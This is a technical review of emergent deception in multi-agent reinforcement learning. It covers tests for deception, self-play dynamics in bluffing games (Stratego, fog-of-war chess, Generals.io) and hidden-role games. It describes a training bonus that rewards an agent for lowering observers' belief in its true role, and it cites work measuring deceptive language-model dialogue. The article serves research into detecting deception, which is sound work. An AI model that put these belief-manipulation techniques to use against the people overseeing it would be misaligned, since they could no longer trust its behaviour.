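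The reply works only for systems that adapt. The 2024 paper proves that intention inferred from behaviour matches intention based on the agent's own model of the world if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only for strictly more reward. Trained networks often don't meet these conditions. A robot that never encountered an immovable guard in training might still make its usual detours when it faces one. Experimenters can retrain it with such a guard, but the result then describes what the training process responds to, rather than what the original network was doing. The result of retraining is more relevant to whether training finds deception because it increases reward, but it doesn't show whether the robot has anything like a human motive.

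### Concealment, misleading action and false statement

*Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) distinguishes "hiding the real" from "showing the false". Hiding the real is concealment, as when an agent stays out of view or takes a path that fits several goals. An agent shows the false when its actions suggest the wrong goal or it sends a false message.

Research on deceptive path planning, in which a planner chooses routes that disguise their destination, quantifies the difference. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) measures exaggeration, or heading for a decoy, by adding 1 to the probability the observer assigns to the true goal and subtracting the highest probability it assigns to any false goal. Lower scores mean stronger exaggeration. Suppose the guard trusts steps to the right as much as steps to the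 left, and picks a door at random if the robot takes the direct route up the middle.

| Robot's path on camera | Guard's probability for the true door | Exaggeration score | Robot's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true door | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Up the middle | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Towards the false door | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Misleading the guard earns more than concealment here only because the guard relies too heavily on what it sees. At the equilibrium of the feint game, complete concealment was worth more than feinting.

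*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) would call the middle path "equivocal" deception, because the observer finds a true and a false goal equally likely. The causal-game definition of 2022 and the survey by Chen and colleagues also count some omissions as deception, whereas Fallis and Lewis do not count merely keeping someone ignorant. Research on limited views has a practical reason to keep concealment separate from deception, because an agent outside the observer's window is hidden whatever it does, so being hidden is not evidence that it has learned anything.

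Path planners also differ from ordinary learners in what they optimise. The model in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) includes a reward that depends on the observer's belief, so the designer is rewarding deception directly. A planner's success shows that a path can mislead, but not that a robot rewarded only for reaching its door would find that path.

False statements are easy to count but can be a poor guide to deception. A robot might falsely announce "I am going left" to a guard that ignores it, or mislead the guard with the true statement "I am walking left". *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures of deception with human ratings of 60 conversations between language models. The share of false utterances had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings.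 The correlation was 0.74 for the size of the change in the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it, and 0.79 for the paper's own measure, which compares the listener's error before and after the conversation. Another language model estimated the listener's beliefs, so the belief-based figures depend on the accuracy of its estimates.

### Three tests

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks their definition in every possible situation of a game. They note that this works only in tiny games. In larger ones, experimenters can test the parts of the definition separately.

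The belief test compares the probability the observer assigns to the truth with and without sight of the suspect behaviour. The guard's error about the right-hand door is 0.5 without the camera and 0.8 with it, so the walk adds 0.3. Work on hidden-role games expresses this shift as a Bayes factor, the ratio by which an observation changes the odds, which here is 1/4. The experimenter has to compute the shift separately for robots with different targets, because a well-informed observer is correct on average and pooling all the robots can hide the ones that mislead it. The test is also not enough by itself, because when everyone behaves alike, as the strong and weak signallers do, the shift is zero even if the observer acts wrongly.

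In the **reveal test**, the experimenter shows the observer the hidden variable, lets both agents adapt, and checks whether the behaviour stops. A guard that knows the target always blocks the right-hand door. The detour then earns −0.2 and the straight walk earns 0, so a robot that adapts should walk straight. If it still goes left, the detour has another cause, such as the charger. The detour's penalty matters because without it both paths would earn 0 after the reveal, and the robot might keep going left because it had no incentive to stop.

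To test for **gain**, an experimenter checks whether the benefit depends on the false belief. One way is to blank the guard's camera, so that the guard blocks a door at random. The detour then earns 0.3 and the straight walk 0.5, which makes the detour worse by 0.2. With the camera on, the detour is better by 0.8, so the guard's reaction accounts for the whole advantage. At equilibrium, as with the bluff in the card game, the experimenter has to compare whole policies instead of single moves.

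*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) measures the victim's loss as regret, the difference between what the victim expects from acting on its false beliefs and what it could expect if it saw through the bluff. Regret is useful for judging harm, but Fallis and Lewis argue that deception doesn't require any loss to the receiver, since people tell white lies to spare others embarrassment.

### What would show that the field of view is responsible

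These tests can identify deception in a trained agent, but showing that a limited field of view caused it requires an experiment that changes only the field of view. Shrinking every agent's field of view also makes the potential deceiver worse at navigating and at noticing who is watching, so the cleanest design varies only the observer's. The map, the training time, and the observer's memory and network size should stay the same. Masking the unseen squares instead of removing them from the input keeps the network the same size.

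Rewards also shouldn't depend on how much an agent can see. If a guard earned points for keeping the robot in sight, a wider window would increase its reward and change its incentives, and the experimenter couldn't separate that effect from the effect of seeing more.

The range of widths should include a full view of the map and several steps in between. If misleading moves stop abruptly at some width, as in the feint game, an experiment with only two widths could find no effect or a total one, depending on which widths were chosen. Because a full view of the map still doesn't reveal an agent's goal or role, a further condition should show the observer those as well. If misleading behaviour is just as common with the whole map visible and stops only when the goal is visible, the hidden goal explains it better than the narrow field of view does.

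Each condition also needs many training runs from different random starting points, known as seeds, because a thousand games played by one trained pair are evidence about only one outcome of training. Fallis and Lewis describe a game with one equilibrium in which no signal misleads and another in which some do, and both give the sender a payoff of 10 in every state. Training could settle on either. If a third of runs in some condition produced deceptive policies, the chance of seeing none would be 30 per cent with three runs and less than 2 per cent with ten.

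Finally, the experimenter should pair the trained agents with unfamiliar partners. A robot may be exploiting one guard that has failed to adapt, and its success could vanish against guards from other training runs. Conversely, a private convention that the original partner understands may mislead an unfamiliar one and so look like deception. Measuring the beliefs of both the original and the new partners would separate these cases. Some studies have varied the field of view, but a difference between their wide and narrow conditions is evidence about the effect of sight only to the extent that they controlled for these other explanations.

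## How self-play finds bluffs and feints when positions are hidden

A few lines of algebra give the equilibrium of the two-step feint game. Agents in self-play have to find it by reacting to each other's recent behaviour, and under the simplest learning rules their strategies circle it without ever settling. Much of the recent progress in games with hidden information has come from damping these cycles.

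### How learning goes round in circles

In one version of the feint game, the defender sees the second step 40 per cent of the time and a feint subtracts 0.2 from the attacker's reward. In equilibrium, the attacker feints half the time, and a defender that missed the second step guards the indicated side two-thirds of the time.

Suppose both agents start untrained and choose at random. Each then repeatedly makes small updates, raising the probability of actions that earn more than its average and lowering the probability of the others. Game theorists call this rule the replicator dynamics. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) builds on it to create a Stratego program called DeepNash. In the feint game, very small updates of this kind take the two agents through the following loop.

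| Attacks that start with a feint | How often a defender that missed the second step guards the indicated side | Reward for going straight | Reward for feinting | What changes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.10 | The attacker feints less |
| 34% | 67% | 0.20 | 0.20 | The defender trusts the first step more |
| 50% | 81% | 0.11 | 0.29 | The attacker feints more |
| 66% | 67% | 0.20 | 0.20 | The defender trusts the first step less |

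An untrained defender falls for a feint only half the time, too rarely to make up for the penalty, so the attacker starts by feinting less. Its first step then usually points to the real target, and the defender does better by guarding that side. Once the defender does so more than two-thirds of the time, feints earn more than straight attacks, and the attacker feints more often. When feints exceed half of all attacks, the first step usually points the wrong way. The defender then guards the side it points to less and less often, until both agents are choosing at random again and the cycle repeats.

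Averaged over a whole loop, the attacker feints in exactly half of its attacks and the defender trusts the first step two times in three, as in equilibrium. At any one moment, though, the attacker may feint in 34 to 66 per cent of attacks, so the number of feints counted in a single saved policy depends partly on when training stopped. Other starting points give wider loops. If the attacker starts by feinting 10 per cent of the time against a defender that trusts the first step two times in three, the share of feints later rises to 90 per cent, and the defender's trust ranges from 20 to 97 per cent.

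Larger games behave similarly. In one-move zero-sum games, learning has been proved to keep returning close to where it started, and *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the proof to a class of sequential games with hidden information. (The penalty for feinting makes the feint game not strictly zero-sum, but the penalty doesn't depend on what the defender does, so the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.) One remedy is to use the average of all policies from training. Perolat and colleagues point out that with neural networks, this means either storing every past policy, which takes a lot of memory, or approximating the average, which introduces errors.

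Real training also takes steps of finite size, which makes matters worse. A common rule works on the log-odds of feinting, the logarithm of the chance of a feint divided by the chance of a straight attack:

new log-odds = old log-odds + η × (reward for feinting − reward for going straight).

The defender updates its trust in the same way, and η sets the step size. Near the equilibrium of the feint game, with η = 1, a loop takes about 23 updates and multiplies the agents' distance from equilibrium by about 2.4. With η = 0.1, a loop takes about 220 updates and increases the distance by only 9 per cent. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but the agents move away from equilibrium at any step size.

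### How regularisation damps the cycle

Turning it inward takes a force that pulls the policy towards some fixed reference. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method called magnetic mirror descent, in which each update picks the policy that maximises

expected reward − α × KL(new policy, reference policy) − (1/η) × KL(new policy, old policy).

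KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The α term pulls the policy towards the reference, and the η term limits how far one update can move it. If the reference chooses uniformly at random, the pull is equivalent to a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. In the feint game, the method amounts to dividing the right-hand side of the log-odds rule by 1 + αη. With α and η both at 0.1, each loop shrinks the distance to about an eighth of what it was, so the agents spiral inward and settle.

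They settle near the equilibrium but not at it, because the method keeps pulling them towards randomness. Sokota and D'Orazio's team proved that the method converges in two-player zero-sum games if η is small enough relative to α. When each player makes a single decision, η can be at most α divided by the square of the largest payoff, which is 0.6 in this version of the feint game.

| Strength of the pull, α | Largest step η with guaranteed convergence | Feints once learning settles | Defender's trust once learning settles |
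|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 43% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 45% | 65% |
| 0.02 | 0.056 | 49% | 67% |

A strong pull allows fast learning but distorts the result, while a weak one gets close to equilibrium but requires small updates. One compromise is to start with a strong pull and large updates, then reduce both during training. *NashDreamer* (2026), a study of learning in zero-sum games, notes that nobody has proved this schedule converges, but it has worked well in practice.

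DeepNash uses a different correction that changes the rewards. An agent loses reward for choosing an action more often than a reference policy does and gains reward when its opponent does so. Once learning settles, the learned policy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose at random. The reference policy initially has both players choosing heads 99.9 per cent of the time. Learning first settles with one player choosing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 26 per cent, and further rounds bring both towards 50 per cent.

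Until recently, it was unclear how elaborate the correction needs to be. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms on five large games over some 7,000 training runs. It measured exploitability, which reflects how much the best possible opponent could gain against a policy. The specialised game-theoretic methods did no better than generic ones that adjust the policy towards higher reward. The generic methods still seem to need some source of randomness. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, a policy trained without an entropy bonus became steadily more predictable. A moderate bonus improved its play, but a large one made it worse. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a variant that pulls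 the policy towards a moving average of its own recent versions rather than towards random play. This makes the policy less exploitable on several benchmarks.

Regularisation makes deception harder to identify, because an agent with a bonus for randomness will sometimes feint even when feinting gives it no advantage. If the defender sees the second step 90 per cent of the time, the equilibrium has no feints, but the trained attacker would still feint in about 16 per cent of attacks with α = 0.1 and about 0.6 per cent with α = 0.02. A few misleading moves in a trained policy may therefore be a by-product of the training method. An experimenter can check by reducing α further, since feints that persist are more likely to be there because they help the attacker.

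### Hide-and-seek, where staying out of sight is the reward

The best-known early experiment on line of sight rewarded hiding directly. In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders scored 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Each agent's policy received information about other agents and objects only if they were in the agent's line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, although range sensors also measured distances all around. The critic, which guided training, received the full state of the arena. For the first 40 per cent of each episode the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

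At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and within 10 million more the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had found a strategy the designers had not expected: they climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

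Unlike the loop in the feint game, this sequence kept moving to new strategies because each response changed what the other side could physically do. It also involves concealment more than deception, since a shelter blocks a seeker's view whatever the seeker believes about where the hiders are. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, but these statistics don't show whether a hider ever led a seeker to search in the wrong place. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to the game with one hider, one seeker and a pretrained model that could reflect on earlier rounds. Its agents reached similar strategies much faster, but these too were ways of using tools.

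### Generals.io, where only winning counts

In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players move armies over a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and whoever captures the opponent's base wins. The reward has no term for what players can see. Each player sees only the cells it owns and the eight cells around each of them, and fog of war hides the rest of the map. A public scoreboard shows both sides' total land and total army, so a player can conceal where its army is but not how large it is.

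Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ends. It learned only by playing against its current self, with an entropy bonus that weakened over time and a limit on how much each update could change the policy. An untrained agent almost never finds a base 17 or more steps away, so training began with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages.

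For play against humans, Straka and colleagues averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. After the first few thousand iterations, this averaged network was stronger than the latest one in every comparison, by a margin equivalent to winning about 59 per cent of games. They suggest that it retains good responses to opponents that no longer appear in the latest network's training. That would help if self-play tends to cycle through strategies, but they leave open why averaging works.

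The agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5 per cent) over two months on the game's public ladder. It also beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time, by 189 games to 67.

An agent has to act sensibly on what it cannot see to play this well, and there is some direct evidence that this one tracks hidden positions. Straka and colleagues examined its 56 attention heads, the parts of the network that control which regions of the map feed into a given calculation, and found one that seemed to follow the opponent's base. They divided the map into 64 patches of three by three cells and recorded where this head's attention peaked over 2,048 self-play games.

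| Stage of the game | Peak on the correct patch | Peak within one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, base still unseen | 32% | 79% |
| After seeing the base | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

In one game the head's attention narrowed between turns 44 and 55, although the agent saw nothing new of its opponent. It may have narrowed because a nearby opponent would already have attacked, so the absence of an attack made it more likely that the opponent was far away. If the agent reasons this way, an opponent could exploit it by delaying an attack. But Straka and colleagues do not claim that the head affects the agent's moves, and they didn't test whether misleading moves shift the head's attention.

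Straka and colleagues describe deception as a feature of the game, since a feint towards one flank can mask an attack elsewhere, and an army can circle through the fog to strike an undefended base from behind. They did not test whether their agent makes such moves or count how often it does. The win rate doesn't show this, because a player can also win by expanding faster, timing its attacks better or wasting fewer moves. Researchers would need a rule for recognising a feint, such as a visible advance that turns back just before the main attack lands elsewhere. They would also need to train agents on a fully visible map and compare how often they feint to show that the fog is the reason.

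### Stratego and the bluffs of DeepNash

Researchers have described individual bluffs in much more detail for Stratego. Both players can see where all the pieces stand, but each knows only its own pieces' ranks. When two pieces fight, both players see what they are, and the lower rank usually loses. One exception is the Spy, the weakest movable piece, which captures the strongest piece, the 10, if the Spy attacks first. A piece's movements are therefore evidence about its rank, and a player can move pieces in ways that mislead the opponent.

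Perolat and colleagues show three examples from DeepNash's games against people on the online platform Gravon. In one, DeepNash chased an opposing 8 with a Scout, a piece of rank 2, although only a stronger piece could do so safely. The opponent apparently took the Scout for the 10, tried to capture it with the Spy and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash's hidden piece was the 10, and the opponent, seemingly expecting something weaker, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10 as though it were a Spy, and a few moves later DeepNash captured a 5 with a 7.

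DeepNash also gave up material to keep its pieces hidden. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but assigned that move zero probability, presumably because the capture would have exposed the 9. In another it had lost a 7 and an 8, but the ranks of most of its opponent's strongest pieces had been revealed and none of its own had. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won.

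At least two of the bluffs fit the working definition of deception, because the opponents acted as if they held a false belief and lost pieces as a result. The bluffs are unlikely to be leftover randomness from training, since DeepNash filters out very unlikely moves before it plays. But Perolat and colleagues picked the examples themselves and inferred what the opponents were thinking from their moves. They say they use words like "bluffing" because a human observer might naturally describe the play that way. They don't report how often DeepNash bluffed or whether it would have won less without bluffing.

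It is also unclear how strong the opponents were. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon in April 2022 and reached third place. Sokota and colleagues, who later built the rival program Ataraxos, argue that the best players had mostly left the site by then. The final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match between the two programs, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

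This criticism matters for the bluffs as well as the ranking, because a bluff that fools a new opponent may fail against one who has seen it before.

### Ataraxos and an opponent with time to adapt

Ataraxos faced a stricter test against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, whom it beat 15–1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that the match took place in July 2025 and that *Nature* published the results in October 2026. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

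One network learned to arrange the 40 pieces and another learned to move them, both by self-play. Training began with a strong pull and large updates, then gradually reduced both. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became too predictable, lost much of its ability to keep learning, and was often easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, its play remained underdeveloped.

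They then trained a belief network on games played by the finished policy. Given what one player can see, it predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces one after another to generate complete boards consistent with the evidence. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many to list, so Ataraxos samples boards from this network before each move. It tries out its candidate moves on them, with the move network playing both sides for up to 40 moves. Against Niemeijer, it ran 1,000 of these trials per decision, which took a little over a second.

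The search makes one more small, damped update to the policy for the current position, then draws a move at random from the updated policy, because a player that always chose the move with the best average result would be predictable. Sokota and colleagues compared versions of the program on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, without search | 2095 |
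| Full search with the learned belief network | 2218 |
| Full search with beliefs suited to an opponent that moves at random | 2148 |
| Full search without the penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

Removing the penalty made the program much weaker than not searching at all, because the search then relied on quirks of its own move network that other opponents do not share. The learned beliefs added about 70 points, so treating the opponent's moves as evidence improves play. These beliefs rest on the assumption that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would, so a person who bluffs in unfamiliar ways could in principle mislead the network. Its designers added random noise during training partly to help it cope with such opponents.

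The evidence about how Ataraxos bluffs comes from people who played or watched it. They said that its movements make its pieces hard to identify and that its starting arrangements are less predictable than a human's. They also said that it uses some common bluffs sparingly but tries others that people consider far too risky. Gabriele Farina, who helped develop it, said in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that a person may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, but Ataraxos does not overreact in ways that give away its secrets.

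These are unquantified impressions of style. Some describe concealment, since moving a piece the same way whatever its rank neither informs nor misleads the opponent. The remark about risky bluffs does suggest deception, but it doesn't show how often Ataraxos bluffed or whether the bluffs worked. A researcher could do a proper count using AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, a public archive of all 20 games. A belief network like the program's own could be used to estimate how far each move shifted a well-informed opponent's view of a piece, and in which direction.

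Bluffing matters even more in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players, using search in only one series. Niemeijer, ranked first, lost 26–21 with 3 draws to the move network alone. After those 50 games to study its style, he lost 31–14 with 5 draws to the version with search, so whatever bluffs it used still worked against a strong player who had seen many of them.

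### A worked bluff in fog-of-war chess

Fog-of-war chess keeps the usual pieces but shows each player only the squares their own pieces can legally move to. Nobody announces check, and a player wins by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4. At every turn, Obscuro updates a list of all positions consistent with what it has seen, samples a few hundred of them, and computes an approximate equilibrium for the moves ahead, using an ordinary chess engine to judge the resulting boards. Because it does not learn by self-play, its play is evidence about which moves are worthwhile in this game, but not about whether a learning agent would discover them.

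In one of Obscuro's games against itself, White bluffed by using an undefended bishop to capture on a square that Black's queen defended. In ordinary chess this would be a mistake, because Black would take the bishop. But Black could not see White's queen, which might have been on its starting square, protecting the bishop. Taking the bishop meant risking Black's own queen, so White could get away with the capture.

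Obscuro also hides real attacks, which is concealment rather than deception. In a losing position against the top-ranked player, it sent its queen on a long route around the edge of the board, left its own king exposed and captured the opposing king. Zhang and Sandholm note that Black could easily have defended or counterattacked if it had known about the attack.

The bluffs have to be random and sometimes fail, as in the card game with one hidden card. After one common opening, White can threaten the king with its queen or threaten a pawn with its knight, and no single reply by Black meets both threats. White gains almost the value of a pawn on average by choosing the knight move most of the time and the queen move occasionally. In a sample of 10,000 Obscuro self-play games, ten ended within six moves a side because one player had left its king open to a queen attack. Zhang and Sandholm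 think that most of these games were probably part of optimal play, even though they look like blunders, since an agent that always guarded against the attack would lose more elsewhere.

Whether a program finds bluffs depends on what it assumes about its opponent's view. Some earlier programs for hidden-information chess assumed, for safety, that the opponent could see the whole board. A bluff never works against such an opponent, so bluffing had no value in those programs' calculations. Obscuro's calculations include positions that Obscuro has ruled out but that its opponent may still think possible. Its predecessor soon dropped its own choices in those positions from the calculation, so it could find only bluffs that worked within a few moves.

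## Hidden roles and limited sight

Players in Stratego and Generals.io know who their opponent is, but in a hidden-role game some players don't know who is on their own team, so they have to decide whom to trust as they play. Usually a small team knows everyone's role and a larger team does not. A member of the small team can then pose as a member of the larger team and sabotage it.

Two experiments, Rescue the General and Hidden Agenda, put learning agents with hidden roles on a map where each agent sees only what is nearby. Earlier work on the tabletop game Avalon, which has no map, helps separate the effect of hidden roles from that of limited sight.

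### Avalon, where everyone sees the same table

In five-player Avalon, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies who know each other. Each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission and all five vote openly on it. If a majority approves, the people on the mission secretly choose whether it succeeds. Resistance members must choose success, but a single spy can make the mission fail. The spies win after three failures. One Resistance member, Merlin, also knows who the spies are. Merlin has to use this knowledge discreetly, because after three successes one of the spies guesses who Merlin is. The spies win if the guess is correct, and otherwise the Resistance wins.

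Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built a program called DeepRole for this game. It keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways of assigning the roles. After every vote or mission, it updates these probabilities based on how likely each role was to act that way, and it rules out any assignment that contradicts the result. Suppose a two-person mission fails. Of the ten possible pairs of spies, this rules out the three that include nobody on the mission. If the other seven are equally likely, each person on the mission is a spy with probability 4/7, up from 2/5. A spy can avoid this suspicion by letting an early mission succeed, but that brings the Resistance closer to winning.

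DeepRole learned only from games against itself. On a public website, it won 60.0 per cent of its games with four humans, while a fifth human in its place won 48.1 per cent. As a spy, it won 67.4 per cent, compared with 59.7 per cent for humans. But it played only 43 games as a spy, and the standard error is about 7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The program ignored the chat and sent no messages, and the humans knew which player it was. Serrino and colleagues did not measure whether the humans came to trust it when it was a spy.

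Game theory shows more clearly how much hidden roles affect who wins. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed exact equilibrium values for Avalon, assuming players can send private messages. If everyone knew the teams, the Resistance could always win. With hidden roles and no Merlin, it wins only 30 per cent of five-player games, even with the best possible strategy. Adding Merlin raises this to two thirds. When five copies of DeepRole played each other with Merlin but no messages, the Resistance won 34 per cent of games. The lack of communication probably explains part of the gap.

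So posing as a teammate can be very profitable even in a game where no player has a restricted field of view.

### Rescue the General

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) designed the game Rescue the General so that players could hold very different beliefs about the state of the world. Avalon doesn't allow this because its players share most of their information. In Rescue the General, six soldiers move around a map of 32 by 32 tiles, and the main scenario has three teams.

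| Team | Soldiers | Objective | Range of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | Find the general and kill them | 6 tiles |
| Green | 1 | Harvest trees | 5 tiles |
| Blue | 4 | Drag the general to the edge of the map | 5 tiles |

Red gets 10 points if the general dies and loses 10 if blue completes the rescue, with the opposite scores for blue. If time runs out, red gets 5 points and blue loses 5. Green gets a point for each tree, whatever happens to the general. Soldiers can only move and shoot, not send messages. Each has a personal colour, so others can recognise it later.

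Red sees the role of every soldier in view, while blue and green know only their own. Blue knows which direction the general is in, but moving the general takes two soldiers, so a blue soldier has to cooperate with somebody who might be red. Red can benefit by walking with the rescuers until they lead it to the general.

The extra tile of sight lets red watch another soldier from six tiles away without being seen. However, red must come within three tiles to first notice the general, whereas the others can notice the general from five. A blue soldier standing beside the general will therefore usually see red before red sees the general.

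Aitchison and colleagues give the example of a red soldier that shoots east at the general while a blue soldier watches. If blue knows that the general is there and visible to the shooter, the shot is strong evidence that the shooter is red. If the general is outside blue's field of view, blue sees only a soldier firing east for no obvious reason, which is much weaker evidence. The conclusion red should expect blue to draw therefore depends on what red thinks blue knows about red's view.

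### A reward for misleading others

Aitchison and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called Bayesian belief manipulation. Suppose blue watches a soldier whose true role is red. Let P(z) be the probability blue assigns to role z before the soldier acts, and let π_z(a | h) be the probability that a soldier with role z would take action a after observing history h. Bayes' rule gives blue's new probability that the soldier is red:

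P(red | a) = π_red(a | h) × P(red) / Σ_z π_z(a | h) P(z).

The sum runs over all three roles. Dividing both sides by P(red) gives the factor by which the action changes blue's probability for the truth:

ρ = π_red(a | h) / Σ_z π_z(a | h) P(z).

An action makes blue more likely to recognise red if ρ is above 1, and less likely if ρ is below 1. The training method adds a term proportional to −log ρ to red's reward, which raises the reward for actions that make recognition less likely and lowers it for actions that make recognition more likely.

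The history h is difficult to determine because blue has to guess what red has observed, and red doesn't know blue's guess. The h in the formula is therefore red's estimate of what blue thinks red has seen. The field of view affects the bonus through this estimate, so the same shot can have a different ρ depending on what blue can see.

In this numerical example, a blue soldier has just met another soldier. Of the five others in the game, one is red, one is green and three are blue, so the blue soldier starts with probabilities of 0.2 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.6 for blue. The action probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the logarithms are natural.

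| What the red soldier does | Chance that a red, green or blue soldier would do it, as blue sees things | ρ | Blue's new probability for red | Bonus, −log ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots at the general, whom blue can see | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 4.09 | 0.82 | −1.41 |
| Shoots at the general, of whom blue is unaware | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Walks up to a tree | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.08 | +0.88 |

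Aitchison and colleagues call ρ a Bayes factor, although it multiplies the probability of a role, whereas an ordinary Bayes factor multiplies the odds.

When a blue soldier is certain that the soldier is red, ρ is 1 and further pretence earns nothing. Red also loses nothing by acting openly when nobody could interpret the action correctly. Without discounting, the bonuses from an observer that follows Bayes' rule add up over a game to the logarithm of the ratio between its starting and final probabilities that the soldier is red. A red soldier that lowers this probability from 0.2 to 0.05 receives log 4, about 1.39, whether or not it finds the general. The bonus therefore rewards red for ending the game unrecognised, in addition to its ordinary reward for winning.

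Red can't observe blue's beliefs during a game, so a separate network learned to predict which role other agents thought each agent had and what they expected it to do. The network used information from all agents during training, and the designers could discard the network afterward. They scaled the bonus to roughly a quarter of red's reward so that red would still try to win.

### What red learned with and without the bonus

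Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents in which red received the bonus and four in which it did not. Each set started from a different random seed and trained for 300 million interactions with the game. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure at the end of training | Red without the bonus | Red with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability blue assigned to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
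| Red's average score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

According to the paper, a blue player that knew its own role and otherwise relied on the number of players in each team would average 0.659. By that baseline, blue did worse against deceptive red than if it had ignored everything it saw. But 0.659 lies within both groups' confidence intervals, and with four runs in each group, the difference between the groups is also uncertain. The baseline is also hard to reproduce. The paper uses geometric averages, and for a blue soldier with one red, one green and three blue companions, the geometric average over all six players is about 0.45. If that is the right comparison, blue learned something from watching in both groups, but less when red had the bonus.

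Red's score improved by only 1.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10. If no games timed out, the two averages mean that red won about 6 per cent of games without the bonus and 14 per cent with it. The improvement appeared only near the end of training. Blue took longer to learn to beat a deceptive red soldier than an honest one, but eventually did about as well against both.

With only the ordinary reward and no bonus, red did not learn to deceive its opponents, even though it had a hidden role, they had limited sight, and its interests conflicted directly with blue's. The experimenters could check this because they recorded the bonus each player would have earned, even if the player didn't receive it.

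Aitchison and colleagues suggest two explanations. Deception may be worth less to red than they expected, or an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to learn. The higher score in the runs with the bonus is some evidence that deception was worth something, but the bonus may also have helped in other ways. For example, red earns the bonus mainly when in view of others, so it could have encouraged red to stay near blue soldiers, who know the way to the general.

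Learning was probably part of the problem. Red gains very little from a single harmless-looking move. It has to keep up the act over many moves, find the general and get a shot in before it gets any evidence from the final reward that this was useful. A red soldier that loses more than nine games in ten rarely gets that evidence. Taking a red policy trained with the bonus and continuing to train it without one could help separate the explanations. If it kept deceiving, that would suggest the strategy was worthwhile but hard to discover, whereas if it stopped, the strategy probably wasn't worth keeping.

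The neutral green soldier, by contrast, started out honest and became steadily more deceptive, although it received no bonus for deception. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to imitate green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to stop looking green to survive. If so, green's deception arose from its ordinary reward, because it had to stay alive to harvest trees.

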